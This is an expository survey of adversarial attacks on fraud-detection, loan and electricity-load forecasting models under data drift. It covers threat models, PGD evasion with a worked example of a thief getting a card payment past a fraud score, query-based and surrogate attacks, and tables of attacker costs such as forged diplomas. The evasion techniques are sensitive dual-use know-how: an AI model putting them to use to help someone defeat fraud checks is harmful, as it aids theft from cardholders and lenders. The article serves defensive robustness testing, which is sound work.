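# Adversarial robustness of models on drifting time series and transaction records

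## Drifting data and attacks on models in use

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause a wrong one. Researchers developed most of the theory on images, where a change too faint to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Banks, insurers and grid operators run models on data such as payments, loan applications and meter readings. The patterns in this data shift from month to month, and the people who generate it often stand to gain from a wrong output.

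Two systems serve as examples from here on, a model that scores card payments for fraud and a model that forecasts electricity load.

### The fraud model and the load forecaster

Each payment reaches the fraud model as a record, a row of structured data whose columns are called features. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) gives the amount and the terminal as examples. Others are the type of device and figures that the bank computes from the card's history, such as the number of payments in the past day. The model turns the record into a score, and a decision system acts on that score. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com, describes a system that combines the score with hand-written rules and then lets the request through, asks for more verification, blocks it or passes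 it to a human investigator.

Many fraud models are tree ensembles. A decision tree takes a record through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is above 200 euros or whether the card has paid this merchant before, and ends in a score. An ensemble combines the scores of many trees. Other fraud models are neural networks, which multiply the features by weights, add up the results and pass the sums through a simple non-linear function, over several layers. A network's output generally changes smoothly with its inputs, so an attacker can use its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the inputs raises the output fastest. A tree's output stays flat until some feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. This makes trees hard to attack with gradients, but *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) points to successful attacks on the tree ensembles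 common in finance.

The load forecaster makes each prediction from a window of past values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) used a window of 96 values to predict the next 96. With hourly readings, that is four days of history and four days of forecast. When a new reading comes in, the window moves forward one step and the oldest reading drops out.

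Training either model means choosing parameters that make its loss small. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. For the forecaster, it is usually the average squared difference between forecast and actual load. For the fraud model, it can be the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer.

### Three kinds of drift

A fraud model uses the features of a payment, X, to predict y, whether the payment is fraudulent or genuine. A model trained on last year's payments works this year to the extent that the joint distribution of X and y has stayed the same. Drift is any change in this distribution over time, and researchers classify it by which part of the distribution changes.

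Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. In December, for example, people spend more and buy from shops they have never used. Payments of 400 euros to unfamiliar shops become more common, but they are no more likely to be fraud than in October. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) studies this kind of shift in Belgian card payments from March to May 2015.

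Prior shift is a change in P(y), the share of each class. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. Then the police break up a gang, and fraud falls from 1% of payments to 0.2%, while the remaining frauds look just like the old ones. Out of 10,000 payments, the model used to flag 80 frauds and 99 genuine payments, so 45% of its alarms were right. Now it flags 16 frauds and about 100 genuine payments, so only 14% are right, even though it is no worse at recognising either class. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that such swings can set off drift detectors needlessly. They instead monitor recall and specificity (the shares of frauds and of genuine payments that the model gets right), which stay at 80% and 99% in this example. If the bank reads the model's scores as probabilities,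 it may still need to correct them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that any given payment is fraudulent has also fallen, so the scores are now too high, although they still rank payments in the right order.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | X), the chance of fraud given the features. For example, if thieves start using tiny payments at petrol stations to check whether stolen cards still work, a five-euro fuel payment that used to mean nothing becomes a sign of fraud. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, follow an older convention in calling this "real" drift and covariate shift "virtual", since only concept drift moves the correct boundary between the classes. The labels are slightly misleading, because covariate shift can also increase errors. A model that fitted the rare December-type payments badly will make more mistakes once they are common, even if what counts as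 fraud has not changed.

The petrol-station case also differs from the Christmas case in its cause. Tax and colleagues separate natural drift from adversarial drift, which comes from fraudsters changing their methods until something gets through. They add that updating an upstream model, such as one that screens logins, also causes drift by changing which fraudsters reach the payment stage. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe three features of adversarial drift. It changes only the malicious class, it depends on the model in use, because attackers probe that model first, and it is meant to make that model fail. A bank that deployed a different model would therefore face different drift.

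### Why the truth comes late

Somebody has to learn the right answers, or labels, to notice that a model has gone wrong. Awad and Sengar define label delay as the time between the arrival of the features and the arrival of the true label. This delay can be long for payments. Tax and colleagues report that an investigator may settle a case within minutes or days, but that notices from outside the company take days to weeks. Many of these notices are chargebacks, in which the customer's bank reverses a card payment. Stripe's *Chargeback time limits in the UK* gives the standard limit there as 120 days, and 540 in some circumstances, so a January payment that nobody has disputed by March may still turn out to be fraud.

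Some labels never arrive. When the system blocks a payment, there is no chargeback and often no proof of whether it was fraudulent, so the model's decisions determine which of its mistakes anyone can discover. Companies can avoid this problem by approving a random share of all payments as a control group, which means knowingly letting some fraud through.

Late labels hide concept drift in particular. Tax and colleagues point out that until the labels arrive, a change in P(y | X) is visible only if P(X) changes too. The bank in the petrol-station example might notice an unusual number of five-euro fuel payments, but if there are too few thieves to stand out from ordinary customers, it can't detect the change until complaints start. The load forecaster is better off because meters report the actual load for every forecast hour, so the whole forecast can be checked after four days.

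### Evasion and poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, most commonly when an attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data. Evasion happens after deployment, when an attacker changes an input, but not the model, to get the output they want. For example, a thief might split a 900-euro purchase into three smaller ones to stay under the fraud threshold, or someone might slightly alter live meter readings to lower a load forecast.

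*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) treats evasion as the main danger in card fraud. Fraudsters can rarely access the training set, and even many of them working together would struggle to make enough payments to sway a model trained on a processor's enormous daily volume. The paper adds that a bank that retrains to keep up with drift often gives extra weight to its newest data, so fewer payments may be enough. A fraudulent payment that evades detection can also enter a later training set labelled "genuine".

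### The attack as a search within a budget

Let x be the input, y its correct label or value, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. An evasion attack can then be written as a search for a change δ:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

S is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from this set in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, arguing that we must specify what the attacker may do before we can say what a model resists. For images, S is usually every change no larger than a limit ε, called the perturbation budget.

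A norm defines the size of a perturbation δ. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single feature. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4. An L-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε at once, whereas under an L2 budget a large change in one feature leaves less for the rest.

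Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to carry out the search when gradients are available. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step has left the budget, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats. For an L-infinity budget, with α as the step size, one round is

new x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of L) )

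where "sign" keeps only the direction for each feature, up or down, and Π is the move back into the budget.

In this example, a fraud score uses two scaled features. x₁ is the amount, with one unit equal to 50 euros, and x₂ is the time since the card's last payment, with one unit equal to ten hours. The score is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.5. A thief's payment at (1.1, 0.4) has z = 0.8 and p = 0.69, so the bank would block it. The true label is y = 1, fraud. For this kind of model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is (p − y) times the weights, here −0.31 × (2, −1) = (−0.62, 0.31). Its signs are minus and plus, so the thief can increase the loss by spending less and waiting longer. With a step of 0.2 and a budget of 0.3, the attack runs as follows.

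| | Amount x₁ | Gap x₂ | Score p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| After one step | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Second step, before the move back | 0.7 | 0.8 | outside the budget | |
| Second step, after the move back | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The second step would have changed both features by 0.4 from their starting values, so PGD limits each change to 0.3. The payment now passes, but it is 15 euros smaller and made three hours later. It would not have passed under an L2 budget of 0.3, because the best change within that budget, about (−0.27, +0.13), lowers the score only to 0.53.

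PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget and runs many times, in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They tested neural networks on two image collections, and the finding does not carry over to tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient.

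The same search gives a defence. Adversarial training chooses the parameters that make the average loss smallest *after* the attacker has made it as large as possible:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Any protection covers only changes within the set S, so if S is badly chosen, the model will be robust to the wrong attacks.

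### Where the image assumptions break down

In a photograph, a small norm is a reasonable proxy for "looks the same to a person", and all pixels share the same scale and are equally easy to change. Neither is true of a payment record. In the worked example, a 15-euro cut and a three-hour delay counted as equal changes under the budget of 0.3 only because of the scaling. With amounts in units of 100 euros, the same budget would have allowed a cut of 30 euros. The two changes are also not equally bad for the thief, because a cut reduces the takings, while a delay gives the cardholder time to report the card stolen.

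Some features cannot change in small steps. Models often store a category such as device type as a group of columns, with a 1 for the device in use and 0 elsewhere, and a gradient step can produce a payment that is 0.7 phone and 0.3 laptop. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a testing tool that counts such a row as invalid, along with rows that have two active categories or none. Norms also do not account for relations between columns. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of an applicant whose altered income no longer fits the stated employment, which an inspector or an automatic check could flag. On a well-known set of census records, *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) found that a one-step gradient attack produced rows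 that visibly departed from the original data.

The attacker cannot control other features. Lunghi and colleagues mention the average number of recent frauds at a terminal, which the bank computes and the attacker normally cannot even look up. Many features also summarise a card's past payments, and the attacker cannot set these one by one because a single new payment changes the daily total, the average amount and the time since the last purchase together. PGD may find a combination of values that fools the model but that no real sequence of payments could produce.

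A norm budget can also make the attacker too weak, although these objections all suggest that it makes the attacker too strong. Halving the amount or going to a different shop may be a very large change under any norm yet easy for a thief, and a test limited to small changes would not include it. A good result under a norm budget is therefore not a safe lower limit on robustness, and the tester has to define S by what people can actually do to a record.

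In a time series, consecutive windows of 96 readings share 95 of them, so one reading appears in up to 96 windows. An attack designed for images treats each window as a separate image, so it may raise the reading for Tuesday noon in one window and lower it in the next. But the grid operator stores only one number for Tuesday noon, and the attacker cannot change it once it is recorded. Su and colleagues therefore require a single change per time point, the same in every window that contains it. They also limit each change to 10% of the reading, so a reading of 500 megawatts can change by up to 50 megawatts and a reading of zero cannot change.

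## What the attacker wants and knows

The attack in the worked PGD example raised the model's training loss, but a thief wants goods or money. A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It should start with the outcome the attacker profits from, and the loss function for the attack then follows from that outcome. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that the attacker's goal should be defined in terms of the whole system, because real attackers want more than to fool the model and have to get past every other layer of defence.

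### Turning goals into loss functions

The simplest goal is to get one bad record accepted. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write it with a budget in money instead of distance:

find x′ such that F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x′ is the altered record, F is the model's decision and c is what the change costs the attacker. A cost can be assigned to a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, for which distance means little, and raising a feature can cost more than lowering it. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so in practice the attack maximises the ordinary loss under the same budget. The two aims differ once the payment passes. Lowering the fraud score from 0.48 to 0.10 triples the loss but gains the thief nothing, except a safety margin if they don't know part of the record.

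In industrial control, the falsified record is often a sensor reading. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who alters the flow readings at a tank of sulphuric acid so that the anomaly detector misses an overflow.

A thief who wants the most money cares which payments get through. A payment of $2,000 that evades detection is worth far more than one of $200, and Kireev and colleagues capture this with a utility, the gain minus the cost:

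u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The attacker goes ahead only if u reaches a minimum profit τ. If altering a record does not change the gain g, each record has its own cost budget of g − τ. A test that gives every payment the same budget therefore underestimates how much an attacker would spend on the large ones.

Over many payments, the thief also has to keep the card working. Suppose that the bank blocks a card at its first declined payment, that a payment of *a* euros passes with probability q, and that the thief has time for n attempts. The expected takings are

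a · (q + q² + … + qⁿ)

If the attack ends at the first blocked payment, payments of 50 euros that pass 95% of the time bring in about 381 euros over ten attempts, while payments of 900 euros that pass 40% of the time bring in 600. With no time limit, the small payments bring in more, 950 euros against 600. The best attack depends on how soon the cardholder notices, which no single-record loss measures. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that learns by trial and error under such limits, although it counts successful frauds rather than euros.

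Against the load forecaster f, the crudest goal is to make the forecast wrong in any direction. The natural choice is to maximise the squared error, but the attacker doesn't know the true load, because it lies in the future. They can use the forecast from the unaltered window in its place:

maximise the average of ( f(x + δ) − f(x) )²

This expression is flat at δ = 0, so PGD has to start from a random point.

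Most attackers would profit only from forecast errors in a particular direction. Suppose the original forecast is 500 megawatts for each of two hours, and an attack changes it to 550 and 450. The average squared change is 2,500, but the operator still buys the right total. An attack that changes the forecast to 470 for both hours has an average squared change of only 900 but leaves the operator 60 megawatt-hours short. An attacker who gains from a shortage should therefore minimise the average of f(x + δ), and one who wants a specific forecast curve should minimise the distance to that curve.

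To cause false alarms, the attacker starts from genuine records, with y = 0, and raises their scores by maximising −log(1 − p). Success depends on how many alarms investigators can check. If they can check 200 cases a day and the model already raises 180, another 100 will leave 80 cases unchecked, and some of those may be real fraud. A tester should count the alarms above capacity, since the average rise in score is a poor measure of the overload.

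### What the attacker knows

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and black-box if the attacker has minimal knowledge or none and can at most send queries. Gray-box covers everything in between, including both an attacker who knows the type of model but not its weights and one who holds similar training data. These two would attack in different ways, so it is more useful to list what the attacker has.

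| The attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Weights | Exact gradients for a neural network, exact thresholds for trees, and unlimited practice offline |
| Feature list | A choice of which behaviour to change, such as waiting longer between payments |
| Preprocessing | Translation of an action into model inputs, for example whether "the past day" means since midnight or the last 24 hours |
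| Training data or similar data | A surrogate |
| Scores | An estimate of the gradient from small changes |
| Accept-or-reject answers only | A search for the boundary between the two |
| Nothing | Guesses, and imitation of ordinary customers |

Testers usually assume white-box access because it gives the worst case and because security engineers have long held that secrets leak. Lunghi and colleagues assume a weaker attacker for card fraud. They grant that a skilled attacker could obtain any single piece of information, for instance by deceiving an employee, but doubt that anyone could do it often enough to threaten the whole system. Their attacker knows how the bank builds its features but not the model's weights, which change over time. Their argument is more convincing for card histories than for weights, because a thief needs a new history for every card, while one leaked copy of the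 model works for all cards until the bank retrains it.

Even a full copy of the model does not reveal the record that it will score. Lunghi and colleagues divide a payment's features into those the attacker controls, such as the amount, those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as the card number, and those the attacker does not know, such as the card's past payments. The thief in the PGD example could work out the attack only because they knew when the card was last used. Earlier attacks on a bank's fraud system assumed that the attacker had put malware on the victim's device to learn such things, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card.

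By contrast, much of a load forecaster's input is public, since forecasters typically use weather and the calendar as well as past load, but outsiders do not have the weights. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses the white-box attack as a benchmark and adds two attackers it describes as more realistic, one with historical data and one with a limited number of queries.

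### Surrogates, transfer and the price of a query

An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate on their own records, run a white-box attack such as PGD against it, and submit the result to the target. This works to the extent that the attack transfers to the target. NIST cites findings that different models often learn partly overlapping decision boundaries, and that transfer depends on the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

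To build a surrogate of a card-fraud detector, an attacker usually needs labelled payments. Lunghi and colleagues consider these so hard to get that they call such attacks extremely hard to apply. Old data or another bank's data may work if the patterns are similar enough. A thief can also imitate genuine payments without labels, because fraud is so rare that almost any leaked batch is mostly genuine. Laboratory tests often leave out the difficulty of getting data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which perturbations made on a simple linear model transferred to a tree ensemble with 94% efficacy, but both models were built from the same public dataset of card payments.

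An attacker can instead query the target model directly. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the slope for one feature by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two scores. For a window of 96 readings, one gradient step takes 192 queries. An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "declined" has to find the decision boundary, for example by testing the midpoint between a payment that passes and one that fails, then halving the gap repeatedly.

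Such a search keeps landing on the wrong side. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured existing attacks of this kind on image classifiers and found that at least half of the queries got flagged, meaning that the model put them in the class the attacker wanted to avoid. Researchers had been counting all queries equally. The paper proposes to price them separately:

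cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries and c₀ the small cost of making any query. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries and c_flagged the extra cost of each, such as a suspended account or, for a thief, the loss of the card. The least costly attack in the comparison made 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. If each flagged payment lost a thief a stolen card worth 20 euros, learning to get a single payment through would cost 4,880 euros at that rate.

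The formula needs one change for card fraud, because each accepted query is a completed theft that brings in money. Lunghi and colleagues note that attackers of image models send many queries before each real attack, whereas every payment a fraudster makes is both a query and an attack. The fraudster must therefore weigh trying something new against repeating what already works.

Attackers can also replace queries likely to be flagged with safer ones. Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but in some cases this required hundreds of times more unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that making millions of unflagged queries also takes substantial resources. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

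An attacker who queries a load forecaster does not risk a declined transaction, but may have limited access to the model. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) assumes that the forecaster runs as a cloud service, which an attacker can query without breaking into the operator's network. If the operator runs its own model and publishes one forecast a day, an outsider sees only that one output, for inputs they did not choose.

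### What real attackers do

Most of the attackers described so far exist only in laboratories. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which was in daily use. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages (the figure in NIST is 4,600), most of which were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, according to NIST, the team identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

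Both searches could miss a careful attacker. A page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain ones. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment sees the amount, the shop and the time, which look the same whether the thief computed them or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still reports no concrete evidence of a gradient attack, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors rather than a new search.

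There is better evidence that attackers don't need gradients. In a 2021 contest to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so using fewer queries may have taken more working time. Academic papers rarely measure that kind of effort. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences, three gave any cost in dollars. Of the same 88, 78 looked only at deep learning, although many fraud models are tree ensembles.

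Documented frauds are consistent with this. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that US states used for unemployment benefits. NIST lists masks, deepfakes, and photos or videos of other people among the methods. US prosecutors described a man who wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million scheme. In card fraud, *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) describes an attack that was exposed by a familiar pattern of merchant types and wrong security codes, and warns that fraudsters keep moving into newer areas such as cryptocurrency purchases. Lunghi and colleagues cite evidence that most fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's earlier behaviour when they first use a stolen card, which is some support for assuming that they don't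 know the card's history.

Someone may already have made money by falsifying sensor data. On 6 April 2026, the reading from a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris rose by 4°C in twelve minutes. Euronews (2026) reports that the betting site Polymarket settled its Paris temperature bets on this sensor, and that one user who had bet on an unexpectedly warm day made almost €30,000. A second spike followed, on 15 April according to DL News or 19 April according to Euronews. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the weather agency Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. The story that someone used a hair dryer is still a rumour. Load forecasters depend on public weather readings of the same type, but these bets were settled directly on the sensor's reading, so a tamperer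 would not have needed to fool a model.

There is less evidence on trading models. Zeng and colleagues describe a laboratory result in which a PGD attack added orders to a simulated order book with limited capital. They also mention the "Flash Crash" as an example of how local disturbances might spread, but this is an analogy. Published lists of real-world attacks also need careful interpretation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such lists and identifies a category of cases in which academics attacked realistic or even live systems without malice. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone other than academics would attempt it.

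### The NIST and financial-AI taxonomies

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three goals are to disrupt a service's availability, violate the integrity of its outputs, and compromise privacy. The six capabilities are query access, limits on control over labels, and control of the training data, the test data, the model or the source code. Evasion requires control of the test data and counts as an integrity violation. Attacks that cause false alarms are harder to classify, because they produce wrong outputs but aim to take investigators' time away from real cases, which is closer to an attack on availability.

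Zeng and colleagues (2026) group 17 types of attack on financial AI by stage of the system's life, with six in training and updating, four in deployment and inference, and seven in operation and monitoring. The four in deployment and inference are input manipulation, single-step gradient attacks, optimisation-based attacks such as PGD, and transfer-based attacks. They pay more attention to financial constraints, such as the need for accounts to balance, and to the losses that attacks cause.

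The financial taxonomy is less helpful for describing an attacker's goal or level of knowledge. An attack's category can depend on whether it took one gradient step or fifty, which makes little difference to a bank. The survey also classes FRAUD-RLA as an optimisation-based method. Its summary assumes that such methods have white-box access, but FRAUD-RLA doesn't need the model's weights. The financial taxonomy and NIST also classify attacks on face verification differently. NIST treats the masks and deepfakes used against ID.me as evasion, while Zeng and colleagues put deepfakes in the operation phase, separate from attacks on decision boundaries. A tester can use NIST's categories for goals and knowledge, and the financial taxonomy as a checklist of entry points and consequences.

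### Threat models for the two systems

The table lists the attacker's goals and knowledge for the fraud model and for a version of the load forecaster that also takes temperatures as input. The main attacker in each column knows only what an outsider could plausibly learn. The last row adds a white-box test, because the lack of recorded gradient attacks is only weak evidence that none will happen. The 5% threshold for the forecaster is an example, and an operator would set it at the error that starts to cost money.

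| | Fraud model | Load forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A thief with a batch of stolen cards | A trader who profits if the operator buys too little power in advance |
| Goal | The most money before the cards stop working | A forecast that is too low over the next 96 hours |
| The attack maximises | Total accepted amounts minus costs | The negative of the average forecast |
| Success | More money than the same cards yield to a thief who does not adapt | An average forecast at least 5% below the unaltered one |
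| Knows | Amount, shop and time of their own payments, and roughly which features banks use | Public temperatures, past load and common model designs |
| Does not know | Weights, threshold, the card's earlier payments | Weights, exact preprocessing |
| Sees after each attempt | Accepted or declined | At most the published forecast |
| Price of an attempt | A decline can cost the card | Discovery of the false readings; practice on a surrogate is nearly free |
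| Observed conduct behind it | Fraudsters change methods and seem to ignore the cardholder's history | Suspected tampering with a weather sensor to win bets |
| Still an assumption | The thief adapts systematically to each answer | False temperatures reach the forecaster, and the surrogate resembles it |
| Worst case to test as well | Full access to the weights and the card's history | Full access to the weights and preprocessing |

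## Which changes to a record are possible

The threat models above are incomplete without S, the set of changes the attacker may make. A change to a record belongs in S if the resulting record could exist, the attacker could bring the change about, and the change would be worth its cost. A loan application with a negative income is impossible. An application with a better internal risk grade could exist, but the applicant can't set the grade. An applicant could buy a fake diploma for $1,000, but would be unlikely to do so to get a $500 loan.

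### Four types of rule

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) looks for one way to write the rules for loan applications, network traffic, malware and phishing links. A follow-up, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), lists four types of rule: immutability, bounds, data type and relations between features.

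An immutable feature is one the attacker cannot change. The loan data come from the online lender Lending Club, and the 2021 paper treats the 19 features the lender controls as immutable. Bounds are the lowest and highest values a feature can take. The loan data have 94 bounds, a minimum and a maximum for each of 47 features. The data type determines whether a feature can hold any number, only whole numbers, or a category. Relations are constraints between features. For example, the hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address. In the paper, the loan data have 10 relations and the network traffic has 360.

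Of the four constraint types, only immutability depends on the attacker; the other three determine whether a record is valid. An application with a different risk grade would still be valid, but the applicant cannot change the grade. A dishonest employee who could edit it would face the same bounds, data types and relations but fewer immutable features. It therefore makes sense to store the validity rules separately from the threat model and its list of immutable features, so that the same rules can be used for every attacker.

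### Writing the rules down

Simonetto and co-authors give a small grammar that covers all four types. In simplified form:

- A rule compares two expressions (using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >), or requires a feature to take a value from a list, or joins two rules with AND or OR.
- An expression is a number, a feature, the original value of a feature, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷.

| Type | In words | In the grammar |
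|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The applicant can't change the risk grade | grade = original grade |
| Bounds | The lender offers 1,000 to 40,000 | amount ≥ 1,000 AND amount ≤ 40,000 |
| Data type | The term is 36 or 60 months | term is one of {36, 60} |
| Relation | The hostname is part of the address | hostname length ≤ address length |
| Relation | If an address contains "http", it contains a slash | count of "http" = 0 OR count of "/" > 0 |

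The last row shows how to write "if … then" in a grammar that has only AND and OR. Original values are also useful when a feature can change in only one direction. For example, the rules for the traffic data let the operator of a network of hijacked computers open more connections but not reduce their number, so the constraint is connections ≥ original connections.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes every rule more compactly as g(x) ≤ b, where g(x) is a quantity computed from the record and b is the limit it must not exceed. An equality then takes two rules, one for each direction. In both notations, a program can calculate how far a record is from obeying a rule, and the attacks in the next section use that distance to guide their search.

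### The loan instalment

For a loan with monthly interest rate r and a term of n months, the monthly instalment is

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 10,000 × 0.0143077 / 0.43077, or about 332.14, since 1.01³⁶ is about 1.43077. An attack might lower the amount to 9,000 because the model is more likely to accept smaller loans.

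| | Amount | Instalment | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 10,000 | 332.14 | Yes |
| Attack changes only the amount | 9,000 | 332.14 | No |
| Attack also updates the instalment | 9,000 | 298.93 | Yes |

The second record passes every check on a single feature because each of the two numbers appears in many genuine loans, but no loan at this rate and term has both.

The lender stores the instalment to the nearest cent, whereas the formula gives 332.143, so a rule that tests for exact equality would reject almost every genuine loan. The rule needs a tolerance of half a cent, or more if the stored interest rate is also rounded. The grammar also has no operator for powers. If the lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans, a tester can write one rule for each term, with the power written as repeated multiplication, and join the two rules with OR.

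The instalment belongs in a separate group of dependent features, which nobody sets directly but which change whenever their inputs do. If it were marked as immutable, the loan amount could not change either. With the instalment fixed at 332.14, a 9,000 loan would have to run for 31.8 months, which the lender doesn't offer. The 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues handles dependent features with a repair step that recomputes any feature that a rule sets equal to an expression.

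### Whether the change pays

The cost budgets and utilities of Kireev and colleagues need a price for every change. They assume that costs add up across features:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + c₂(x₂, x′₂) + …

They set prices for changing records in two financial datasets, one of about 600,000 card payments and one of 300,000 home-loan applications. Some of the prices come from darknet marketplaces and others are guesses.

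| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Payment: different type of device | $0.10 |
| Payment: different email provider | $0.20 |
| Payment: different type of card | $20 |
| Loan: day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Loan: new phone number | $10 |
| Loan: putting a car in someone else's name for a while | $100 |
| Loan: forged document, such as a diploma | $1,000 |
| Loan: each extra dollar of income | $1 |

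Costs need not grow in proportion to the change. One way to raise a credit score is to pay someone with a good score to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance between the buyer's score and the maximum of 1. Going from x to x′ then costs

10,000 × log₂( (1 − x) / (1 − x′) )

so moving from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as moving from 0.9 to 0.95. A norm would count the first change as five times larger.

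For card payments, an attacker with $10 can afford a new device type and email provider, which together cost 30 cents, but not a new type of card. This attacker succeeded on 45% of the payments that the models had classified correctly, averaged over a linear model, a tree ensemble and a neural network. An attacker with $30, who can afford all three changes, succeeded on 57%, so most of the successes needed only the first two changes. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

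The average profit on home loans was between $400,000 and $600,000. This figure counts the whole loan as gain, which is right for an applicant who plans to disappear with the money, but not for one who exaggerates their income and intends to repay.

The framework also affects which defence looks best. On the home loans, training a model against attackers with the same budget for every record gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers, who spend in proportion to the gain, and at one setting it raised their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers helped against both kinds, so Kireev and colleagues recommend this training to a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective.

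A defender doesn't need to know exactly what each change costs an attacker, because a model that resists an attacker who pays $5 for a change also resists one who pays $20. Low estimates are safe, but they can reduce the model's accuracy. Training the payment model against a $30 budget reduced its accuracy so much that a cruder defence, blanking out every feature the attacker could change, did better. That defence lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where guessing gives about 50%. On a third dataset, of Twitter bots, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. Blanking out features is an easy experiment to run before any attack, and it shows how much the model depends on information that an attacker controls.

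The main weakness of these experiments is that they account for the cost of changes but simplify which changes are valid. They treat the changeable features as independent and leave out those that depend on each other. In a real application, raising the income would also change the debt-to-income ratio, so a tester needs the rules relating the features as well as the price of changing each one.

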